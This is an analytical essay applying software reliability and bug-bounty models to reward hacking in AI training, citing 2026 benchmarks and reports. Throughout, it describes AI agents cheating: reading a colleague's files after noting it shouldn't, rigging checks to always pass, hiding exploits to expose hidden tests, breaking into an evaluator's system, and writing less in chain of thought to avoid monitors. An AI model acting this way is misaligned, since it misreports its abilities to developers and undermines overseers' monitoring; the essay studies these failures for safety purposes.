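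In a simple mathematical model, training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses this model to study faulty rewards. It splits the reward into a part that tracks whether an output is acceptable and a spurious part, and each part multiplies the probability by its own factor. In one small example, training lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward had looked like a good predictor of acceptability.

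As an idealized calculation, suppose each update multiplies the odds of a rewarded exploit by e^0.5, or about 1.65. (The odds are p/(1 − p), the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) After n updates the odds are e^(n/2) times what they were at the start, and the exploit makes up half of all samples once the odds reach 1. If each of the three faults were the only one in the grader, and each update used 1,000 samples, the figures would be:

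| Fault | Chance per sample at the start | Updates needed to pass one half | Average wait for the first appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 in 100 | 10 | first update |
| Occasional | 1 in 10,000 | 19 | 10 updates |
| Rare | 1 in 1,000,000 | 28 | 1,000 updates |

The rare exploit starts ten thousand times less likely than the common one but needs less than three times as many updates, because the number of updates grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. Under a fixed profile, the rare exploit's rate would have stayed at one in a million.

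The last two columns conflict for the rare fault. The figure of 28 assumes that every update raises the odds, but an update cannot reinforce a behavior that is missing from its batch. If the odds rise only when the batch contains the exploit at least once, the first appearance takes about 1,000 updates and the second about 600 more, with the gaps continuing to shrink. The tenth comes around update 2,530, and the exploit's probability passes one half about 30 updates later. The developers would have seen about ten failures in some 2.5 million samples, and very soon afterward the policy would produce the exploit almost every time.

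These numbers are illustrative. A real policy would probably change less after one occurrence in 1,000 samples than after 500. The multiplier also depends on how much better the exploit scores than everything else the policy does. If the policy can already get the full score without the exploit, the exploit has no advantage and its odds don't change. Exploits should therefore spread most on tasks that the policy can't do.

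Finished models provide some evidence for this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an extreme case. AISI accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system.

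The direct evidence for amplification comes from an experiment that Rogero describes. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, trained OpenAI's o3 further and checked what it did when human instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. As training went on, the model increasingly did what the grader would reward instead of what the instructions said.

The failure rate in Jelinski and Moranda's model is constant between repairs, but it rises when a learning policy searches for exploits. This makes the model's assumption that faults are repaired immediately much more important. If the developers notice an exploit the first time it appears and fix the fault, training can't amplify it. If they miss it, the failure rate rises, but the exploit also becomes much easier to notice. Training a policy can be a very good way to find faults if someone reads its outputs.

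A patch takes away the exploit's reward, so later updates favor whatever now scores best. That may be honest work or another exploit, in which case the optimizer has rerouted. Suppose all three faults are present and earn equal reward. At the tenth update, the common exploit's frequency passes one half, and the same multiplication has raised the occasional exploit's from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 170. If the developers then patch the common fault, so that triggering it scores no better than honest work, the occasional exploit takes over after 11 more updates instead of 19. This again assumes that every update acts on average behavior, which is optimistic for an exploit this rare. As an example of rerouting, Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

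### Exploits that the policy never samples

Search can miss an exploit that is rare enough. If the rare exploit had a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in each sample, it would take about a billion updates of 1,000 samples each to appear once, far more than anyone is likely to run. The grader would still have the fault, but this policy would almost certainly never learn to use it.

The best reason to think that failures could run out even under search is that developers only need to patch the reachable exploits, those that a given searcher can find with a given amount of effort. A policy of fixed ability, trained for a limited time, may reach only a few, and its developers might manage to patch them all.

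The limit is harder to apply to policies built on language models, because their samples are far from random. A program that typed random characters would almost never produce a command that opens the grader's answer file. A language model was trained on a lot of text about graders and files, and it may arrive at the command by reasoning. Rogero reproduces notes that OpenAI's models wrote during training, including one model's plan to make a checking function always report success. Nobody knows the starting probability of such an exploit, and it may be much higher than its difficulty suggests.

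*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) provides the closest thing to a measurement. It gives agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) a difficult task that the user clearly expects them to do honestly. Most of its ten categories also include a planted clue. For example, a photograph that the agent has to locate may carry hidden data that point to a file with the right coordinates. An agent that comes across the clue is counted as cheating only if it tries to use it.

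On matched examples from four tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than the newer GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also acted on fewer of the clues they found. The first result fits the exploration limit, since an agent that never learns of an answer file can't open it. The second has more to do with how inclined a model is to use what it finds. Both results come from finished models, so they show what a policy can reach at the start of further training, not how that training would change it. There are also large exceptions to the averages. In the full results, GPT-5 cheated on 95 percent of the creative writing tasks, compared with 35 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

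### How growth moves the limit

Better policies find exploits sooner, even if nobody rewards them for it. If a rare exploit takes ten steps in a row and a policy gets each step right one time in four, it completes the exploit about once in a million tries. A successor that gets each step right half the time completes it about once in 1,000 tries, and one that gets each step right nine times in ten completes it in more than a third of its tries.

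The grader is unchanged in this example, but at 1,000 samples per update, the wait for the exploit to first appear has fallen from about 1,000 updates to about one. After that, the optimizer's search determines how often it recurs. A developer who had patched every exploit the first policy used would have had no reason to know about this one.

Greater capability can also reduce the exploit's advantage, and with it the multiplier. Honest work takes many steps too, and a policy that has become better at each of them may earn full marks without cheating. The arithmetic therefore gives good reason to expect that more capable policies *can* exploit more faults, but it doesn't show whether they will cheat more.

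### When training stops

Developers usually freeze a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before they release it. After that, a given prompt always produces the same probabilities over outputs. If the mix of tasks also stays the same, each exploit occurs at a constant rate, which is all the classical reliability models require. Testers can run the model a few hundred times and estimate how often it cheats, much as they would any other failure rate.

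This objection is correct, so the argument from search applies to training and not to every use of a trained model. But the estimate depends on the tasks and prompts, and Phan and colleagues found that small changes to these can have very large effects. In a chess test from an earlier evaluation, the prompt asked the agent to beat the best chess algorithms, and GPT-6 Astra secretly consulted a chess engine in 90 percent of its games. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that the prompt asked about its ability against other players, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell to 15 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30 percent to zero.

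They also tried adding one of two short instructions to the prompts across all ten categories:

| Agent | Original prompt | With "Don't cheat!" | With a reminder to work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 58.9% | 79.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 17.0% | 22.0% |

GPT-6 Astra's score varies by a factor of 17 across the columns, although the weights are the same in each. The scores average ten categories, one of which measures how far an agent shifts its estimates to please the user. Changing the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, can matter as much. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases with its developer's harness and in 96.6 percent with a general one. Like Bishop's reactor program, a frozen model has a constant failure rate only when people use it in the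 same way.

A frozen model can also search within a single run. In one of Phan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein, and the checking program rejected seven designs in a row. The agent then looked for a colleague's submitted designs, wrote that it should not read them, and opened the file in its next action. AISI likewise found that models sometimes tried more than one way of cheating in the same run. A tester can still get a valid rate by counting each run as one trial, but not by counting each action as one, because later actions depend on earlier failures.

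The weights stay frozen only until the next version. If the developers patch the grader and leave the model alone, they remove one fault and leave the policy's behavior as it was, as in Jelinski and Moranda's model. If they patch the model by training it further, they may change the rates of all its exploits at once, by amounts they can't determine from the old failure record.

### Search without intention

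The calculation assumes only that samples vary and that the update favors high scores, so the policy doesn't have to want to find exploits for this to happen.

A harmless example from 2026 involves a reward model that OpenAI built to give its AI a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Rogero recounts that models trained on it learned to mention them, and that OpenAI used those outputs to train new models, until several versions of ChatGPT seemed fixated on goblins. Presumably nobody would say the models had been looking for a weakness in the reward.

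Similarly, AISI uses "cheating" to mean actions that are out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive. The models it tested often wrote nothing about the cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

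Other cases look more deliberate. Claude Opus 5 wrote that reading the colleague's file would misrepresent its abilities, and then read it. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Whether such reasoning amounts to an intention is a hard question, but the reliability argument doesn't depend on the answer. The reasoning does matter for the exploration limit, because a policy that reasons about how its grader works will probably sample exploits that blind variation would take a very long time to produce.

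### Whether more capable models cheat more

The classic experiments on growth are in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). They used nine faulty reward functions across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues trained policies on the faulty reward (the proxy), then measured their performance on the reward the designers wanted. To vary capability, they changed the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

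The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases the drop came with a sudden change in behavior. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller policies let their car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp so that highway traffic never had to slow down, which raised the average speed but left the people in that car stuck. Testing only the smaller policies would not have revealed this behavior.

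Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training, which is closer to search. In Riverraid they rewarded a policy for staying alive but penalized jerky movement too lightly. With more training, the true reward first rose and then fell. In these experiments, then, search and growth could each do harm without the other.

In one Riverraid experiment, making the policy larger helped. Pan and colleagues gave the plane a proxy reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game score as the true reward. Larger policies flew better, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints, so the proxy and true rewards rose together. Some policies, however, found a bug that kept the plane from moving at the start of the level, which earned them a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

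The policies were small, and the researchers had deliberately made the rewards faulty. The experiments establish that growth can cause reward hacking, but four of the nine proxy rewards showed no misalignment, and nine hand-picked rewards aren't enough to estimate how often growth causes reward hacking in practice.

The counts from 2026 don't show a consistent link between how capable a coding model is and how often it hacks. Rogero summarizes three comparisons and calls the results mixed, which seems fair. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except for the GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which gives models tests they can't pass honestly, showed the same pattern, except for the Claude models. SpecBench showed less reward hacking from more capable models.

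AISI found no clear trend either. It used an automated monitor to look for cheating in tests where a model has to break into a simulated system within set limits. According to The Decoder, the rate of attempted cheating was 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (over 475 runs), 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs, chance can move a rate by about three percentage points either way, so the three GPT models are hard to tell apart if the other two had a similar number of runs. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. It suggests that the details of training, including alignment training, affect cheating at least as much as raw capability does.

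GPT-5.6 Sol looks much worse in an evaluation by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would judge its work. The cheating was so common that METR could not reliably measure Sol's ability. METR normally estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 if the affected attempts were left out, and more than 270 if cheating counted as success.

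It is tempting to read this as cheating that grew with capability. But METR did not believe that Sol was far ahead of other leading models at software and research, so a jump in ability is a poor explanation for its record. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and tasks affects the rates it observes. (OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

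Cheating rates can also fall sharply from one model to the next. Over the nine *CheatBench* categories other than flattery, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 48.8 percent of cases, and the figure for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, works out to about 11 percent. The security company Gray Swan obtained a similar ranking with 25 scenarios of its own. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports reward hacking rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also among the worst in *CheatBench*, at 78 and 75 percent. Differences this large between leading models fit AISI's view that training matters a great deal, and make it very hard to believe that capability alone determines the rate.

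The link between capability and the *kind* of exploit is clearer. Rogero traces a progression from a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race, through models that stole answer keys, to the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to cheat on a test. These cases are not a controlled comparison, and newer models also have more tools and access than the boat did. Still, no improvement in the boat's training could have led it to attack another company's servers. A reliability growth model tracks only the rate of cheating, which can fall even as the set of reachable exploits grows.

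Even the rate is uncertain when the searcher can affect what the monitors see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly released. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover misaligned behavior in general, so they are only a rough guide to reward hacking. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating there.

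The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's misbehavior and 40 percent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. There is no evidence that detection fell nearly that much. OpenAI's findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and its other evaluations also favor Astra. But METR warned in its report on Sol that a model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A few days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

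## What it means for exploit discovery to converge

Developers who patch one exploit after another hope that the search will converge, which can mean four different things: searchers find new exploits less often per unit of effort, the best remaining exploit is worth less than the earlier ones were, the next exploit takes more effort to find, or no reachable exploit remains.

In the Goel-Okumoto model, three of these four claims are true together. The number of faults falls toward zero, so failures become rarer and the wait for the next one gets longer. The model treats all failures alike, so it leaves out their value. Once somebody is searching for exploits, any of the four claims can be true while another is false.

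### How the four claims come apart

Discoveries can become rarer even if there are always more faults to find. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes that a program has infinitely many faults, each causing failures at a fixed fraction of the previous one's rate. If that fraction is one half, removing the ten most frequent faults cuts the program's failure rate by a factor of about a thousand, but infinitely many faults remain. The paper justifies assuming infinitely many faults by noting that repairs can introduce new ones or leave old ones partly in place.

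Exploits can also become rarer without becoming less valuable. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examines 35 bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. After a programme's launch, the chance of finding a bug fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, but later bugs earned higher rewards on average. On that curve, searchers find bugs about 40 percent as often in week 100 as in week 10, but the total never levels off, and a programme that runs ten times as long yields about four times as many bugs. Rewards are only a rough guide to value, though, since a programme may pay more simply because its bugs have become harder to find.

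With a reward function, the value of the best remaining exploit may matter more than the number of exploits. Suppose honest work scores 80 points and the developers have patched every exploit that scores more than 60. Hundreds of exploits may remain, but training should not favor them, because honest work scores better. That may be all the developers need. But if they add harder tasks, on which the policy's honest work scores only 30, training could favor the remaining exploits that score more than that.

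When exploits come in families, a team can find more of them per hour even as each new discovery takes more effort. Suppose a team at first needs 100 hours to find each exploit. Later it needs 500 hours to have a new idea, but the idea opens ten exploits at once. The effort to the next discovery has risen fivefold, while the number of exploits per hour has doubled. Exploits per hour can also fall because beginners have replaced experts, even though an expert would still need only 100 hours to find one.

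The rate of discovery may also stay constant until a searcher has found every exploit within her reach. Suppose she knows 20 tricks, all of which work, and tries one an hour while the developers patch each exploit she reports. She finds one exploit an hour for 20 hours and then finds no more.

### When the searchers leave

A falling count of new exploits is weaker evidence of convergence than a falling rate per unit of effort, because the count may be falling only because people are searching less. If searchers find 10 exploits in 100 hours one month and 4 in 20 hours the next, the count has dropped by 60 percent, but the number per hour has doubled.

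Maillart and colleagues found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in a given bug bounty programme, and that new programmes drew researchers away from older ones. Their 1/t^0.4 curve therefore reflects both the growing difficulty of finding bugs and the departure of researchers.

Searchers can also come back. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examined Google's bug bounty program after it raised its maximum reward for top-tier bugs from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Reports of such bugs rose from 0.33 to 3.33 a month, and reports of all bugs rose by about 13 a month. The top-tier figures come from only about 26 bugs, but the low rate of reports before the increase did not mean that Google was running out of serious bugs.

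Attackers may stop searching because the gain no longer justifies the effort. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) derives when this happens in a game where the defender invests in security and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up if the defender's rate of finding vulnerabilities, multiplied by the rate of repairing breaches, reaches a threshold. The threshold is the attacker's gain per unit of access time, multiplied by her speed at finding exploits and divided by the cost of her effort.

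In Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative units, the threshold is 4, so a defender with both rates at 2 just meets it and there are no attacks. If access becomes twice as valuable, the threshold rises to 8. The attacker then starts searching again and succeeds with probability 1 − √(4/8), or about 29 percent. The system had the same vulnerabilities when there were no attacks.

A policy in training doesn't leave for these reasons, because the developers pay for its samples and keep drawing them whether or not they contain exploits. This makes training records easier to interpret than bounty records, as long as the developers count and inspect the samples.

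### A clean search belongs to one searcher

The claim that no reachable exploit remains usually rests on a search that found nothing. Software testers have studied this situation closely for fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of altered inputs to other software and detect crashes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed methods from ecology to estimate what a fuzzer has missed. If many species turn up only once in an ecologist's sample of insects, there are probably more species that she hasn't caught. Böhme applied the same reasoning to the paths that inputs take through a program's code.

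His example is a week-long run of the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. After one day and about 125 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimator divides that number by the number of inputs to estimate the chance that the next input will take a new path, which was about 1 in 1.3 million. By the end of the week, AFL had generated 973 million inputs, found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths, and caused no crashes.

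Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme answers that a tester can at least estimate the likelihood that they are absent. He is right about AFL's next input, but he says in a footnote that the statistical claims hold only over AFL's search space, meaning the inputs it can produce by altering its starting files with its own methods. Somebody who understands the image format might write a file that AFL would practically never produce, and the estimate of 99.7 percent coverage doesn't apply to such a file. The crash detector also checked for memory errors, so an exploit of another kind could have gone unnoticed.

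Forecasts can also fail when the searcher stays the same. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had executed 70.5 percent of the program's statements. Böhme's method predicted that this would rise to 71.7 percent in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3 percent. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling, in which earlier results affect which inputs it tries next. Most of his other forecasts came within a percentage point, but when a searcher learns from its results, coverage can still jump after it seems to have leveled off.

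*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) says that the reachable parts of a real-world program cannot be calculated from its code, so they have to be estimated. It proposes checking the estimators on synthetic programs whose reachable parts are known.

The number of attempts also limits what a search that finds nothing can show. If a red team makes 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, one can be 95 percent confident that its chance of success per attempt is below about 3 in 1,000. The same team could still easily succeed with 100,000 more attempts, and the bound doesn't apply to a different team. Maillart and colleagues interpret their results as supporting a theory that each researcher brings her own skills and mindset to a program, and so tests it in an environment of her own.

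Reliability engineers can sometimes correct for such a difference. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* gives a way to estimate a confidence bound when the test profile differs from the profile in actual use. For a protection system in a power plant, engineers may know roughly how often each kind of demand will occur, but nobody has comparable estimates for an attacker who hasn't attacked yet or a policy that hasn't been trained yet.

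Bishop and Bloomfield proved an upper bound of N/(et) on how often people will run into a surviving fault if they keep using a program as before. The bound does not help here, because a searcher who knows where the fault is can trigger it on the first try.

### Two illustrative models

A patch may open a new exploit, or reveal an old one by making it the best option left. The numbers in the two illustrative models below do not come from any real system.

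Suppose developers start with 20 exploits and each patch opens or reveals m more on average. For m below 1, the expected total is 20/(1 − m), by the formula for imperfect repair from the first section. At m = 0.8, the developers can expect to patch 100 exploits, in rounds averaging 20, 16, 12.8 and so on. At m = 1, each round is as large as the last on average, and the expected total is infinite.

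The total is very sensitive to m when m is close to 1. It is 100 at m = 0.8, 200 at m = 0.9 and 400 at m = 0.95, and developers who have seen only a few rounds could hardly tell these values of m apart. Chance also makes the total harder to predict. If the number of exploits that follow each patch has a Poisson distribution, the total at m = 0.8 has a standard deviation of about 45, so 60 or 140 patches would not be unusual.

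The formula also assumes that m stays the same, which is more plausible if patches create new exploits than if they only reveal existing ones. A finite supply of existing exploits must eventually run out, so m will fall.

The other model adds exploits that arrive from outside. Suppose g exploits become reachable each month, because the developers add features or train a more capable policy, and the developers patch a fraction c of the S exploits that are open. Each patch again opens or reveals m more. The number of open exploits stops changing when arrivals equal patches:

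g + mcS = cS, so S = g/(c(1 − m))

With g = 6 and c = 0.5, the number of open exploits settles at 12 if patches have no side effects and at 60 if m = 0.8. In the second case, the developers patch 30 exploits a month to keep up with 6 new ones from outside. Discovery has converged in the sense that the count is steady, but 60 exploits are open at any time.

A steady decline can precede such a plateau. If the developers in the second case start with 200 open exploits, the gap between the current number and 60 shrinks by a tenth each month. After a year about 100 exploits are open, and the number of patches per month has fallen from 100 to 50. An engineer who fitted a Goel-Okumoto curve to that year might forecast that the exploits would run out, but they would level off at 60. The number of open exploits would fall to zero only if g were zero.

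### A pool that refills and a queue that can overflow

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) builds a more detailed model of the same kind for organizations that keep changing their software. Each system has a pool of latent (undiscovered) vulnerabilities. New code, updates and configuration mistakes add to the pool. It shrinks as people discover vulnerabilities or remove them without noticing, for example by shutting down an old service. The discoveries that are real and worth fixing join a queue for repair.

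The repair team can fix only so many vulnerabilities a month, so the queue remains stable in the long run only if, on average, fewer actionable vulnerabilities arrive than the team can repair. The illustrative model above had no such limit, because its developers patched half of the open vulnerabilities, however many there were.

Suppose that in Faghani's model developers introduce 10 vulnerabilities a month, 2 disappear without being discovered, and searchers find a tenth of the latent pool each month. The pool settles at 80, which gives 8 discoveries a month. If half are worth fixing, 4 a month join the repair queue, and a team that can repair 5 keeps up. If AI then triples the share of the pool found each month, arrivals at the queue jump to 12 a month, and the queue grows from 4 to about 20 over the next seven months. But the faster discovery also shrinks the latent pool, which settles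 at about 27, and arrivals return to 4 a month.

Faster discovery therefore leaves fewer hidden vulnerabilities but doesn't permanently change the number found each month. In the example, searchers eventually put in three times as much effort for the same 8 discoveries, yet the pool never empties. Faghani notes that it would empty only if developers stopped introducing vulnerabilities.

Faghani doesn't tie new vulnerabilities to repairs, but the side effects of patches are easy to add. If 6 exploits become reachable each month and m = 0.8, the total number to patch is 6/(1 − 0.8), or 30 a month. A team that can patch only 20 a month will acquire 6 + 16 = 22 in that time, so its backlog will grow by 2 a month indefinitely. Without side effects, the same team would have more than three times the capacity it needed.

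The stability condition follows from the assumptions, but Faghani's simulation adds little evidence about real organizations. It uses 260 synthetic systems, and Faghani leaves the mutual adaptation of attackers and defenders to future work. The paper's abstract says that in networks with a few highly connected hubs, cutting the connections between systems can limit compromise more than faster repair can, but in the reported results for such a network, faster repair led to a lower risk score than cutting connections did (0.66 compared with 0.83).

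### Conditions that favor convergence

Majumdar and Chavan prove that developers will eventually close every exploit under four conditions. The number of exploits, N, is finite. In every round of testing, each open exploit has at least a fixed positive chance ε of being found. The developers repair every exploit that is found, and later updates don't undo the repairs. An exploit then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t, and the chance that any exploit survives is at most N(1 − ε)^t. The expected time until none is left is at most N/ε rounds. This last bound is loose. With 100 exploits and ε = 0.01, it is 10,000 rounds, but by the probability bound, about 760 rounds are enough to close them all with 95 percent confidence.

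It is easy to guarantee that the number of attacks is finite, but that guarantee may not be very useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 units each, far too many to test or to patch one at a time. The number also grows whenever a model accepts longer inputs or gains a tool. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the set of possible attacks keeps growing, defenders may eventually block every individual attack and still have some attack open at every moment. For example, if one new exploit becomes reachable each month and developers always patch it a month later, every exploit gets patched, but one is always open.

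Developers can limit this growth by restricting a model's tools and permissions, capping the length of its inputs, and not adding features while they patch. Some of these choices make the system less useful, and a product that has to read any web page can't have a small attack surface.

The huge number of possible attacks is less of a problem when each patch closes a whole family of exploits. Majumdar and Chavan compare such patches with patches that each close a single attack, for a tester who samples attacks at random. With 1,000 attacks and patches that each close one, the tester needs about 7,500 samples on average to find them all. If the attacks fall into 20 equal families and each patch closes a family, the tester needs about 72 to find an attack from every family. For example, removing a coding policy's permission to change the test files closes every exploit that depends on changing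 them, while blocking a particular editing command leaves other editing commands available. How much a patch closes is largely a design choice, but developers have to recognize the family from the few members they have seen, and a family that testers rarely encounter can stay open for a long time.

Developers can partly control side effects. In the first illustration, reducing m from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the expected number of patches from 100 to 33. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks that every update must block, along with harmless inputs it must let through, so that an update can't pass by blocking everything. They also warn that one successful retest is not enough for a system that behaves randomly. If an exploit works in one run out of ten, a patch that does nothing will pass a single retest 90 percent of the time. When the patch is further training,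 developers can test for side effects but have less control over them, because fine-tuning can weaken earlier protections.

Defenders also have to keep searching. Their chance of finding an exploit may decline over time, but they will still eventually find it if the chances for all future rounds add up to infinity. Suppose the chance is 10 percent in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly chances add up to only 20 percent, and the probability that defenders never find the exploit is about 81 percent. If the chance instead falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its original value in successive years, the sum grows without limit and they are certain to find the exploit eventually, though it may take a very long time. The search budget is a design choice, as is the repair capacity in Faghani's model. Reports of actual attacks also count as discoveries, but they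 arrive only after the harm.

The last condition is that the searcher's capability is bounded, which keeps g from growing. Developers can meet this condition during training because they decide how large the policy is, how long to train it and which tools it has. They can hold these fixed while they patch the exploits the policy finds. The condition stops holding when they train a more capable successor. Developers can't control outside attackers in this way, since attackers can buy better models or spend more on the search whenever a successful attack becomes valuable enough.

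## Whether vulnerability hunting and bug bounties run short of bugs

Public vulnerability databases go back to the 1990s and cover programs that many people have searched, so they are a good place to look for signs that searchers run short of bugs. But the databases don't record search effort, so in most studies of them, a fall in discoveries could mean either that fewer bugs remain or that people searched less.

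### Four operating systems

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* examines whether hunting for vulnerabilities and publishing them does any measurable good. Publishing a vulnerability helps attackers exploit it against anyone slow to install the patch, but it also stops attackers from finding the same vulnerability later and using it in secret. That benefit is large only if they probably would have found it. If searchers will eventually find 40 of a program's vulnerabilities, the chance that someone else would have found a particular one is up to 80 percent if the program has 50, but under 1 percent if it has 5,000. The argument for hunting therefore depends on whether hunters are visibly using up the supply.

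Rescorla took his data from the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities. He followed four operating systems from their release dates, counted the vulnerabilities reported in each quarter, and fitted a straight line to each series:

| Operating system | Release | Vulnerabilities | Change in the quarterly count, per quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
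| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the chance of getting a slope at least this far from zero if the true rate were constant. None of the p-values is below the usual 0.05 threshold. The exponential curve of the Goel-Okumoto model did no better, and for Windows NT the fitting procedure failed. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

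Another version of the study used Red Hat 6.2 instead of 7.0. Ozment reports that Rescorla could fit both curves to Red Hat 6.2, but not to the other three systems, and did not test whether the curves predicted later reports.

Failing to rule out a constant rate is weak evidence that the rate was constant. The fitted line for Red Hat 7.0 falls from about eight vulnerabilities a quarter to fewer than two in under three years, and the line for FreeBSD falls from about five to a little over one. Both declines are steep, but with only 39 or 51 reports over a dozen quarters, they could be due to chance. The two older systems, Windows NT and Solaris, have about seven years of data each. The line for Windows NT is flat and the line for Solaris falls gently, which is better evidence that nobody was exhausting the supply quickly.

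Rescorla also combined all 1,391 vulnerabilities whose age he could estimate. He knew this would exaggerate the decline, because a program released in 2000 could not yet have five-year-old vulnerabilities. Even so, the fastest decline he could get from the data had a half-life of about two and a half years. When he repeated the exponential fit with only the most severe vulnerabilities, they declined slightly more slowly than the rest.

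He could not correct for effort because his only measure of it was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was what he was trying to explain.

### Seven and a half years of OpenBSD

The dates in ICAT were also a problem. People who find a vulnerability often check only recent versions of a program, so an old mistake can look new in the index. Ozment avoided this by reading through the source code of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers prioritize security and keep a public record of every change. For each vulnerability, he worked out when it entered the code and when developers fixed it.

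Ozment (2005), in *Software Security Growth Modeling*, applied this method to vulnerabilities that were already in OpenBSD 2.2 when it came out. Counting closely related vulnerabilities as one discovery, he recorded 68: 19 in 1998, 17 in each of the next two years, 13 in 2001 and 2 in the first five months of 2002. Three of the seven reliability growth models he tried passed his tests of fit and accuracy on these data, but none passed when he counted all 79 vulnerabilities separately. Even with the 68, a statistical test for a trend could not exclude a constant rate of discovery.

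A longer record made the decline clearer. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD from version 2.3, released in May 1998, until November 2005. They counted 140 vulnerabilities, including 87 "foundational" ones that were already in the code when version 2.3 came out. Searchers reported 58 of these 87 in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. In a trend test, the decline became statistically significant only by the end of the sixth year, so a study as short as Rescorla's records for FreeBSD and Red Hat would probably have missed it.

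The supply was still shrinking slowly. Half of the foundational vulnerabilities found had survived at least 2.6 years after the release, and the true median is longer because more presumably remained undiscovered. Ozment had estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, but he later attached a note saying that the decline started later and was slower than he had predicted.

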